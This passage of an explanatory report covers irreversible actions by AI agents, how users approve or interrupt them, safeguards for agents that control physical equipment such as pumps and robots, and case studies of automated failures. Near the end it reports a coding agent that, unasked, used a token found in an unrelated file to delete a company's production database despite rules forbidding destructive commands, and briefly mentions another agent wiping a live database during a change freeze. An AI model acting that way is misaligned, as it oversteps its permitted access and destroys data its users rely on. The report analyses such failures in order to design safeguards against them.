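This can make a very large difference. Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks of 100 calls each, and 800 of those calls, or 0.8%, are irreversible. If each irreversible call falls in a different task, 80% of the tasks contain an irreversible action, but if the calls fill eight tasks completely, only 0.8% do. The 55% lies between these extremes, and nobody can work out the true figure from Anthropic's isolated calls. Still, a tiny average per call can mean irreversible actions in most tasks. A company deciding whether to use an agent needs to know how many tasks of its own kind would include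 one.

The kind of work in the sample probably also explains much of the low average. Software engineering made up nearly half of Anthropic's calls, and programmers have spent decades making their mistakes easy to undo. Version control systems keep earlier copies of the code. On GitHub's platform, as Richards and colleagues describe, the agent works in a fresh, temporary environment and submits its changes as a pull request, a proposal that the project's developers can decline. File operations made up 39.9% of the agent's calls, and commands to the computer made up 37.4%. Only 3.8% were operations on GitHub itself, such as reading issues or posting comments that other people might see.

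Developers often discard code that agents write. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, only 59% of the agents' code survived into the version that users saved to their projects. Users deleted about 30% of what the agents wrote, and the agents themselves rewrote much of the other code that did not survive. By contrast, a business cannot take back letters that an agent has already sent to its customers.

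Some evidence suggests that agents are shifting towards work that is harder to undo. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. The share of sessions devoted mainly to operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21% between October 2025 and April 2026. A mistake in a running system can affect its users before anyone corrects it.

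### Do users catch bad actions?

Users of Claude Code can approve actions one at a time, or let the agent continue and interrupt it if something looks wrong. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that experienced users did more of both letting go and stepping in. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Meanwhile, interruptions rose from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is the agent's stretch of work between one user message and the next stop.)

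Anthropic interprets this as users moving from checking every step to watching the work and intervening when necessary. This is plausible, but the company also offers less reassuring explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a default setting that required them to approve each action. Among customers' agents, human involvement was also lower on harder work, appearing in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex.

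Later evidence suggests that many approvals involve little checking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. That approval rate would be reasonable if nearly all the requests were harmless, so Anthropic had a research firm test 1,053 paid participants. Partway through a coding session, the firm replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command, and 143 people (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

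The participants worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage their own projects, so they may have been less careful. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval with an automated check, which it began making the default on most individual and team plans on August 14, 2026. The approval figures from February therefore predate that change.

People did better in a smaller experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), which tested whether they would approve actions that went beyond what they had asked for. Participants who had to decide on all 18 of the agent's actions approved 40% of the excessive ones they saw. Another group wrote rules in advance for what the agent could do, what it could never do and when it had to ask. They faced only about 11 requests each but approved 67% of the excessive actions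 that reached them, so fatigue from too many requests can't be the whole explanation. They may have assumed that their rules had already blocked anything dangerous.

Users seem to check plans more carefully than individual permission requests. According to Anthropic, they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes and 3% of the permission requests. This fits Anthropic's June 2026 study, in which people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. However, an irreversible step may be part of how the work is done, so a user can approve a sensible plan to tidy a database and never notice the command that deletes the only copy of a table.

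Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026) watched agents more or less closely depending on the risk and complexity of the task, their trust in the agent and the time available. One felt that following the agent too closely made a user "more of a maintainer of AI" and defeated the purpose of having an agent.

The agent can also stop and ask. Anthropic found that Claude Code paused for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and that it paused more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues report that agents rarely stop to ask, though most of their data also comes from Claude Code. The two studies may be counting different things, since Anthropic includes pauses in which the agent offers a choice between approaches.

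Most correction happens after the agent has acted. In Baumann and colleagues' data, users interrupted 4.5% of turns but pushed back against the agent's output in 45.7%, often by correcting it or reporting a failure. Objecting afterwards is usually soon enough for code that a developer can discard, but it may be too late for a payment or an email. The user's chance to prevent those mistakes is when the agent asks for approval, and people often approve such requests.

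### Very little about physical action

Stein's classification has a category for tools that act on the physical world, such as robotic arms and laboratory equipment. But only 664 tools (about 0.4% of the total) are for industrial and agricultural processes, and 199 (about 0.1%) are for energy and power systems. The chart of stakes also leaves out occupations with no associated tools, and nearly all of those occupations involve work away from a computer.

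Moving reactive chemicals is the clearest physical activity among Anthropic's examples. It has the second-highest risk score in the table above and the lowest autonomy score, which would be a sensible combination if people were directing each move. But the moves may have been simulated, and Anthropic published no separate figure for how many physical actions agents take or how many of those can be undone.

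These small numbers don't show that automated physical action is rare. BART's trains, the reservoir valves in Grants Pass and Waymo's robotaxis can all act without an MCP server or a call to Claude. A language-model agent could also easily be missing from both counts. If the Mill Street utility kept its valve tool private, the tool would not appear among Stein's 177,436. If its agent ran on Claude, its calls could enter Anthropic's sample, but Anthropic's published groups exclude any activity that too few customers share.

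## Why are the stakes higher when an agent controls physical equipment?

Physical actions seem to be a small share of what language-model agents do, but a single one can injure people or ruin property. The equipment usually belongs to a cyber-physical system, in which software senses and controls a physical process through sensors and actuators. In factories and public infrastructure, engineers call this hardware and software operational technology (OT). OT runs dams, treats wastewater and directs traffic, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance for infrastructure owners from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies.

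### A backup won't dry out a cellar

The effects of an agent's physical actions can be harder to undo than its changes to code, which a programmer can usually reverse by going back to an earlier copy. The Mill Street utility can reopen valve 17 soon after a false alarm, but a clinic that had to cut short a patient's dialysis because the valve closed can't get the treatment time back. If a storage tank overflows into somebody's cellar, restoring the utility's records from a backup doesn't undo the flooding.

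Some physical actions do little lasting harm. A BART train that slows down for a false earthquake alert speeds up again and arrives late.

Testing is also harder when the damage lasts. A developer can let a coding agent fail a thousand times in temporary environments, but a utility would not repeatedly flood a street to learn how its pump agent fails. CISA advises owners to start with equipment built for testing, then move to realistic systems with real hardware attached, and only then to the live plant.

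### Twenty minutes to an overflow

Suppose the utility lets its language-model agent run the pump that fills a storage tank. The pump delivers 2 cubic metres of water a minute and the town draws 1.5, so the tank gains 0.5. One night the agent starts the pump, but its loop ends before it makes the call to stop the pump. The tank has room for another 10 cubic metres, so it overflows after 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20 minutes.

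When a coding agent stops halfway through a task, the files stay as they are until somebody comes back to them, but when an agent stops while filling a tank, the pump can keep running. If the tank overflows after 20 minutes and an operator checks it once an hour, the operator has only a one-in-three chance of catching the problem in time, assuming the agent is equally likely to stop at any point in that hour. In the worst case, the agent stops just after a check, and by the next one the tank has been overflowing for 40 minutes and has spilled 20 cubic metres.

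More frequent checks help only if the operator can act in time. If the operator checks every 15 minutes and the pump is a 10-minute drive away, up to 25 minutes can pass between the start of a problem and the operator's arrival, which is too late.

A cheaper solution is a float switch, a float that rises with the water and trips an electrical contact at a fixed height. If the utility sets it to trip when 1 cubic metre of headroom remains, it cuts the pump's power after 18 minutes, when the tank has gained 9 cubic metres. Late at night the town may draw only 1 cubic metre a minute, so the tank gains 1 cubic metre a minute and would overflow after ten minutes. A check every 15 minutes could miss the entire rise. The switch trips after nine minutes because it responds to the water's height, regardless of how fast the water rises. That leaves one minute for the pump to stop, so the switch would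 need to be set lower for a pump that takes longer.

Other processes leave far less time. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, which presents a model for robots, says that operating a robot safely requires responses in under a second. When tested on choosing the right moment to act, such as when to stop pouring coffee, the model was off by 0.96 seconds on average. If it stopped a kettle that late, and the kettle poured 20 millilitres a second, about 19 extra millilitres would come out. CISA warns that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of industrial equipment, which matter most when the AI helps control the equipment.

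### One gauge, and a second pump

The agent observes the tank only through sensor readings. If the level gauge sticks at 10 cubic metres of free space, it will keep reporting that value even as the tank overflows. Corrupted readings made ShakeAlert report an earthquake that never happened.

Ordinary noise is a smaller problem, but correcting for it takes time. If the gauge's readings vary by a cubic metre in either direction, the utility can average the last ten, taken a minute apart. The average is steadier, but it describes the tank as it was about four and a half minutes ago. If the tank is filling at 0.5 cubic metres a minute, the true headroom is now 2.25 cubic metres smaller than the average indicates.

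Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) warn in *Embodied AI*, a policy paper on AI systems that act in the physical world, that a robot's model may also misidentify an object in its camera's view and then produce a plausible but unsafe plan based on that mistake.

A delay becomes more dangerous when the agent's own actions change what it will read next. Suppose readings reach the agent ten minutes late, and the tank has room for 40 cubic metres more water when the agent starts the pump. Five minutes later, the readings still show the water falling because they date from before the pump started. The agent concludes that the pump has failed and starts a second one. Together the pumps deliver 4 cubic metres a minute and the town uses 1.5, so the tank gains 2.5 a minute. It is full 20 minutes after the first pump started, when the agent's latest reading still shows room for 25 cubic metres.

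Every reading in this example is accurate, and both of the agent's decisions look reasonable given those readings. A more capable language model might allow for the delay, but only if the readings are timestamped or someone has told it about the delay. A simple rule against starting the second pump within 15 minutes of the first would also have prevented the overflow.

### People who never chose the agent

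Unlike a developer who chooses to run a coding agent and can stop it, the people who live below the tank didn't choose to have an agent run the pump, and may not know that one does. They can't stop it or switch to another water supply.

Software alone can harm people who never agreed to use it, for example by wrongly stopping their benefit payments. Physical equipment can also injure people simply because they are nearby. A robotaxi can hit a pedestrian who has never used the service, and Perlo and colleagues give the example of a peacekeeping robot that mistakenly injures a passer-by. Requiring a person to approve the agent's actions protects bystanders only if that person judges well, and the approver usually isn't the one who would get hurt.

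### Why the float switch has to be separate

The utility could save the price of the float switch by giving the agent the same rule as an instruction, to stop the pump when headroom falls to 1 cubic metre. But the agent could not have applied that rule in the original accident, because it had already stopped running.

A separate program that reads the same gauge is a better safeguard, but a faulty gauge can make both the agent and the program fail. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Suppose the agent leaves the pump on once in 1,000 fills, and the program fails once in every 100 times the utility needs it. If the two fail independently, the tank overflows once in 100,000 fills. Now suppose a stuck gauge causes half of the agent's mistakes. The program fails in all of those cases because it relies on the same gauge, so the tank overflows about once in 2,000 fills, or about 50 times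 as often.

For this reason, a safety function needs its own sensor and its own way of acting on the equipment. The float switch should cut the pump's power directly, because a switch that only sends the agent a message relies on the agent to respond. The agent also shouldn't have a tool for disabling the switch or changing its setting. Then a programming error, a bad instruction or an intruder in the agent's software can start the pump but can't keep it running after the switch trips. Large plants have more elaborate versions, called safety instrumented systems, which bring a process to a safe state when a measurement passes a limit.

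The utility still has to decide what the safe state is. When a tank is overfull, the safe state is to have the pump off. But if the float jams in the raised position, the pump stays off and the tank eventually runs dry, which is dangerous if there is a fire. Closing valve 17 protects the street from a burst main but also cuts off water to the street's hydrants. For a humanoid robot, cutting the power may be the wrong choice. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* describes a model that continually balances the robot's body as it steps, squats and bends. A robot that relies on this to stay upright can fall on somebody when its motors stop.

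### Where the agencies place AI in a plant

Industrial engineers often describe a plant with the Purdue model, which arranges its devices and networks in levels, from the equipment itself up to the company's business systems. CISA and its partners use it to list established and potential uses of AI:

| Purdue level | At the water utility | Uses of AI in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices, such as sensors and actuators | Level gauge, pump, valve 17 | The devices supply data for training predictive models |
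| 1: local controllers | The controller that starts and stops the pump | Small predictive models that spot anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | The operator's dashboard | Predictive models that detect early signs of faults and alert operators |
| 3: site-wide supervision | The archive of pressure and flow readings | Predictive models that forecast maintenance; recommendations to operators |
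| 4 and 5: business networks | The maintenance schedule and messages to crews | Language models and agents that improve business processes; analysis of plant and office data together |

Predictive models, such as the one that scores leaks, therefore belong mostly at levels 0 to 3, while language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data that the plant has exported. The Mill Street language-model agent doesn't fit this arrangement because it reads the maintenance schedule at level 4 and closes a valve at level 0.

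The table describes typical uses but doesn't forbid any, and the guidance is voluntary. However, its text says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because they may not be reliable enough and can make things up. It also advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop.

Language models have improved a good deal since December 2025, so their unreliability is a weaker reason to install a separate safeguard than it was. The risk of shared failures is still a reason, because even an excellent agent gets its information from a gauge that can stick, and a float switch costs very little.

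The guidance's own worked example is much less risky than the water tank. A fictional company uses a model to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and the main risk is that it replaces a part too early. Its engineers have weeks to question the forecast, while the operator at the tank has 20 minutes.

### Oversight, and a way to carry on without the AI

The guidance's fourth and final principle covers oversight and failure, and starts from the position that humans are ultimately responsible for safety. Owners should list every AI component and whatever relies on it, and set thresholds for safe behaviour. They should also know when the AI is likely to be wrong and how its number of false alarms compares with the number of real faults.

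A model with a low error rate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it monitors 1,000 pumps, two of which are about to fail. If it catches both and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it produces about 12 warnings, ten of them false. Operators would learn to ignore the alarm, and CISA lists distraction from false alarms among the causes of further human error.

The kind of human involvement depends on what the AI does. If it only makes recommendations, staff can review them through their existing process for approving changes. The agencies urge more caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can grow before an operator notices it. Where AI changes the control logic, they suggest requiring a person to step in at points set by safety thresholds, a second kind of sensor or particular changes in the plant's state. At the tank, the utility could require the operator's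 approval to run a second pump, because that raises the net inflow from 0.5 to 2.5 cubic metres a minute.

The agencies also prefer to send plant data out to the AI without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. An agent that receives data this way can analyse the readings and message the operator, but it can't control the pump. This is the most dependable restriction in the guidance, because it doesn't rely on the agent following its instructions or on an operator reading a request. The drawback is that the agent also can't stop a leak that happens overnight.

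When the AI fails, the plant should be able to keep running under conventional automation or manual control. Owners should decide in advance what level of performance triggers the switch, and include AI failures in their safety procedures and emergency plans. The same guidance warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to run the equipment by hand. A manual fallback that nobody has practised for two years may not work, so the utility would need to turn the agent off now and then and have operators run the pumps manually.

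### What robots can do now

In December 2025, the agencies treated language models as office tools. By November 2026, two language models held the top two places in a ranking of systems that control robots, ahead of every model designed for the purpose, according to *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) by Playground, a firm that evaluates robot models. Playground reports that the best system now succeeds at least four times in five on 43% of the tasks the firm has tracked since January 2025, up from 25% three months earlier. It adds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

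The most prominent factory result comes from Gemini Robotics 2.5, a specialised vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and instructions and produces movements. In a trial with the robot maker Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz, humanoid robots worked on active car production lines in Hungary and Germany. They picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed, as 凤凰网科技 reported in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). Another model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The success rate was 96%.

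A 96% success rate means 40 failures in every 1,000 attempts, but Google hasn't published the number of trials, and the published accounts don't define an attempt. If an attempt means placing one bracket, a container that needs ten would be filled correctly about 66% of the time (0.96^10). If it means filling a container with ten brackets, the robots failed on about four brackets per 1,000. A failure could be a dropped bracket, a bracket in the wrong slot or a pause for help. None of these would necessarily hurt anyone, and a robot that placed every bracket correctly could still have bumped into a worker.

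In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and then attempted ten new scenes, keeping the notes and code it had written. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of the 100 test episodes, and the next best model, Claude Fable 5.2, succeeded in 43.

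A robot passes this test if the scene meets a stated condition at the end. The part on the conveyor must be fully seated and the robot's hand open. Every potted plant must get at least 60 millilitres of water, with no more than 20% spilled. A robot can therefore pass after pouring a fifth of the water onto the floor, or fail by standing still and doing no harm. Results also varied widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a toy piano, working an abacus and fitting the conveyor part, but no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

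Results on real hardware are lower, although the tasks differ. In a test by the robotics company XDOF, a two-armed robot attempts each of 16 tasks 30 times. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model to tie a knot in a rope or spread out a T-shirt.

| Test | Successes | Failures per 1,000 attempts | What a failure is |
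|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz trial, real factories | 96% | 40 | Not published |
| Artificial Analysis, simulation | 61% | 390 | The scene doesn't meet the end condition |
| XDOF, real two-armed robot | 41.2% | 588 | The robot doesn't complete the task |

These numbers measure usefulness more than danger, and they can't be used to rank the three systems because the tasks are so different. The number of harmful events per 1,000 hours of work near people would be a better measure of safety. XDOF comes closest to collecting this, since its staff also mark failed grasps and collisions.

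### Risks beyond injury, and tests for them

Perlo and colleagues sort the risks of embodied AI, their term for AI that perceives and acts in the physical world, into four groups:

- Physical risks are deliberate harm, when somebody turns a robot against people, and accidental harm from badly specified goals, faulty hardware or poor understanding. One of their examples is a robot that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table.
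- Informational risks include false answers and loss of privacy. A robot that moves around a home can record far more than a fixed camera.
- Economic risks are the loss of physical jobs, wider inequality between those who own robots and those who don't, and a concentration of power in the owners.
- Social risks include discrimination, unclear responsibility, decisions that nobody can explain and unhealthy attachment to machines.

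Only the first group depends on the mechanisms at work in the tank. The economic risks would require very large numbers of robots, and could arise even if those robots were perfectly safe. Perlo and colleagues acknowledge that many of the risks extend those posed by AI without a body. Their list includes both present and projected harms and doesn't estimate how likely each is. They cite several reports that industrial injuries increased after AI-controlled robots were introduced, which is worrying, though injuries could also rise because the work got faster.

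Safety research on robots is decades old, and some of it can provide mathematical guarantees. Perlo and colleagues mention the control barrier function, a condition that keeps a system inside a safe region. The tank is safe while its headroom, h, is above zero. A simple barrier limits the net inflow to 0.05 × h cubic metres a minute, so the limit is 0.5 at 10 cubic metres of headroom and 0.05 at 1. The headroom then shrinks more and more slowly and never reaches zero, whatever the agent requests. But the guarantee holds only if the level reading is right and the equipment can adjust the flow that finely, so a utility would still want the float switch.

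It is much harder to write such a condition for "don't do anything dangerous in a kitchen", so developers also test how models respond to requests. Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, an open-source set of several hundred prompts that present harmful robot tasks as normal requests. Gemini 4 Argon, a general model, resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for the earlier Gemini Robotics ER 2. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports the 99.5% score alongside the factory trial, but 凤凰网科技 notes that the score isn't for Gemini Robotics 2.5, the model that moved the arms at Mercedes-Benz.

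The improvement is large, from 180 failures per 1,000 prompts to five. But the test used only a few hundred prompts, so 99.5% means perhaps one to five failures, and people who want to misuse a robot can keep trying new wordings. The test also covers only requests, and a robot that refuses every harmful one can still drop a heavy part on someone's foot.

Another weakness of simulated tests is that models trained in simulation often behave differently on real machines, a problem roboticists call the reality gap. A real floor may be wetter, or a real box heavier, than any in the simulation.

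### Are physical systems easier to govern?

Some risks are arguably easier to contain when an agent controls physical equipment. A company can copy a software agent a million times in an afternoon, but somebody has to build, ship and pay for each robot. An inspector can find a robot or a pumping station, and engineers have long experience of making dangerous machines safe. A pump's maximum flow limits the damage it can do in an hour, whereas one faulty software agent may be running in thousands of companies at once.

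The point about slow spread applies more to the machines than to the software that controls them. A new model doubled XDOF's success rate in two months, without a new generation of robot arms. Perlo and colleagues expect such software improvements to shorten the time available for policy. Most of the equipment an agent might control is also already in place. The utility has owned its pumps and valves for years, and giving an agent control of them may take one new tool.

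People can also see equipment running without knowing that an AI agent controls it. A robot on a pavement is easy to notice, but a pump looks the same whether a person, a timer or a language model started it. Some suppliers now build AI into industrial devices, so owners may not know it is there. CISA advises owners to require suppliers, by contract, to disclose AI features and to specify when operators can turn them off.

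Existing safety engineering practice is the best part of the case. The float switch works with any agent, including one the utility has never tested, and a regulator could require it without understanding language models. However, it protects against only one hazard, which somebody anticipated. It wouldn't stop the agent from letting the tank run dry or closing the valve on the wrong street, and each of those needs its own safeguard.

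An engineer can list the hazards of a water tank, but a general-purpose robot in a home has too many to list. Perlo and colleagues argue that existing robot rules and safety tests suit less autonomous machines that don't keep learning. CISA and its partners warn that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure, and that current AI standards mostly concern office computing. So physical systems are probably easier to govern when the equipment is fixed and its dangers are well known, but robots that can attempt almost any task lose most of that advantage.

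## What has gone wrong when automated systems acted on their own?

The public records of five failures are detailed enough to separate what a model or program produced from what other software did with it. Two happened on city streets, one on the stock market, and two in computer systems that language-model agents could reach. The stock market program contained no AI.

### A car that detected a pedestrian and did not brake hard

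On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had built the car from a Volvo XC90. Uber's software was driving, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for the causes of such crashes and doesn't assign legal fault. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data:

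| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label and predicted path | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Drove on |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | About 45 | Alternates between vehicle and "other"; standing still or moving along the next lane | Drove on |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle; standing still, then moving along the next lane | Drove on |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | "Other", standing still, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
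| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Held back from braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | The same | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

The sensors detected the woman when the car was about 107 metres away. By a rough calculation, it could have stopped in about 41 metres, even within the limits Uber had set on its braking.

The trouble started because Uber's driving software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's label. Each time it relabelled a woman walking steadily across the road, it treated her as a new object with no history. It never labelled her a pedestrian. Uber also hadn't programmed the software to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk, although its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and their operators routinely encountered people who did.

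By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software correctly predicted that something was directly ahead. Uber had configured it to delay braking for one second if avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road), or braking that built up too abruptly. During that second, the software would check the hazard and look for another path, and the operator could take over. If the permitted braking could still prevent the collision after that, the car would brake as hard as Uber allowed. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to make a crash less severe.

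Uber built in a short pause before braking because false alarms could make the car brake hard for things that weren't there, which is also dangerous. The NTSB accepts that such a pause may make technical sense, but concludes that ruling out hard braking when a crash was unavoidable made the tests riskier.

The car probably would have hit her even without the pause. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, and at that limit a car loses only about 6 mph in its first second of braking. At the limit Uber adopted after the crash, which is four times higher, it loses about 13 mph. Either would have reduced the 39 mph impact speed, but better prediction would have helped far more. When Uber replayed the crash with newer software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided her.

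The Volvo's own emergency braking might also have prevented the crash, but it was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the scene on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard Volvo XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. Uber later changed its radars' frequency and left Volvo's braking on.

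The operator was the remaining safeguard. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her distraction by her phone, and that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed. She was looking down from 6 seconds until about 1 second before impact, and the software did not alert her when it began to withhold braking. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet that displayed the car's status, but the tablet's data show no input from her in the last 19 minutes, and a cabin camera recorded her looking repeatedly towards the place where she had put her phone. Volvo's emergency braking module recorded nothing because emergency braking was off.

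### A robotaxi that pulled over after a collision

On October 2, 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian at a San Francisco crossing and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi that belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her, stopped briefly, and then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath as it tried to reach the side of the road. The roadside is usually a sensible safe state for a self-driving car in trouble, but trying to get there made this accident worse.

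Cruise (2024) filed reports of two investigations with a California regulator. The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the crash, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise told officials about it.

Exponent thinks that a human driver would probably have hit her too, but would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on. The taxi's software detected a collision, but it had lost track of the woman's exact position and wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so the taxi pulled over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in that lane and could have stayed put, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong.

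The taxi had classified the woman only intermittently, but better classification would not have helped, because Cruise's collision software treated everything that wasn't a vehicle as a pedestrian. Cruise could have prevented the dragging with a rule that the car must not move after touching a person until somebody has checked. This would sometimes leave a taxi blocking traffic after a harmless bump, which seems acceptable. Remote monitoring didn't prevent the dragging. According to an interviewer's notes, one of Cruise's remote staff saw the taxi "already pulling over to the side".

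By the next morning, Cruise's leaders and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. Cruise met that day with the mayor's office, the federal road safety regulator and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), among others. It planned to play a 45-second video from nine cameras and let the officials draw their own conclusions, so nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud in those meetings. In three of them, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly and in full. Cruise gave the media a shorter video that left out the dragging, and kept sharing incomplete footage after it had the full version.

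The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24, saying it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. However, it criticised the company's "passive, nontransparent approach" to disclosure (Fortune, 2024).

There is reason for some caution about the law firm's finding on intent. The firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and it interviewed 88 current or former Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that the report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover GM's. The US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) opened their own investigations, according to Smart Cities Dive, so the law firm's conclusion does not settle the question.

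The taxi's video and logs established what the taxi did. A forensic review of Cruise's systems could not determine which video the company had played for the DMV, so it is still uncertain what the DMV saw. The full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's staff were not notified until 6:28.

### Four million trades from 212 orders

Knight Capital was a US brokerage that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, one of its programs made millions of trades that nobody had ordered, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), explains how this happened. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

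The program split each customer order into smaller ones, which it sent to exchanges until it had filled the original. An old function in it, Power Peg, had done the same job until 2003, when Knight stopped using it but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved the part that counted the shares Power Peg had traded, and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to only seven of the eight servers. When the market opened on August 1, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Because Power Peg no longer counted how many shares had been traded, it kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete.

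In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left holding $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing $3.15 billion of shares it didn't have. Its trades also moved the market, so other investors got better or worse prices than they should have. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume while the price moved by over 10%.

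Knight had several chances to prevent or limit this:

- A second technician could have checked the installation, but Knight had no written rule that required it.
- From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading opened at 9:30.
- The account in which the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders.
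- Senior staff noticed the positions growing at the opening, on a monitoring screen that didn't show the limits.

Staff then tried to fix the fault while the program was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

An automatic check that compared the orders leaving the program with the orders entering it would have worked whatever the cause. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, so it had the technology. It had also had a warning in October 2011, when another of its systems traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could go wrong in a similar way.

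Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, according to NYU SEED's database entry on the case, *Knight Capital Americas LLC*. The SEC had to trace changes to the code over nine years to explain 45 minutes of trading, because a recording of the trades alone would have shown what the program did but not why.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one that customers rely on. The company's founder published an account the next day, and the hosting company, Railway, soon replied.

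According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate set-up for testing, when it hit a credential problem. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do. To do this it needed an API token, a string of characters that authorises commands to Railway, and it found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete data.

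The model's output was a text command that named the volume. Cursor ran the command, and Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume in nine seconds. The command was an ordinary web request of a kind that coding agents send all the time, so a list of dangerous tools might not have included it.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account, which reproduces the same command and confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine. Crane and Railway disagree about who was to blame for the token's powers. Crane says that every Railway token had full authority. Railway says that narrower tokens existed and that this one had access to the whole account, but concedes that its own design made the broad kind easiest to create. Both have something to protect, since Crane had consulted lawyers and Railway sells hosting to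 people who use agents. They still agree that a token made for managing domains could delete a production database.

They also agree that nothing delayed the deletion. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind, but a command sent directly to its system took effect at once. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to direct commands too.

The agent did this even though Crane's project rules and Cursor's own both prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Such instructions are just more text in the model's input, whereas a token without permission to delete would have made Railway refuse the command. Fortune (2025) reported a similar failure from the previous July, when an agent from the software company Replit wiped a live database during a freeze on changes.

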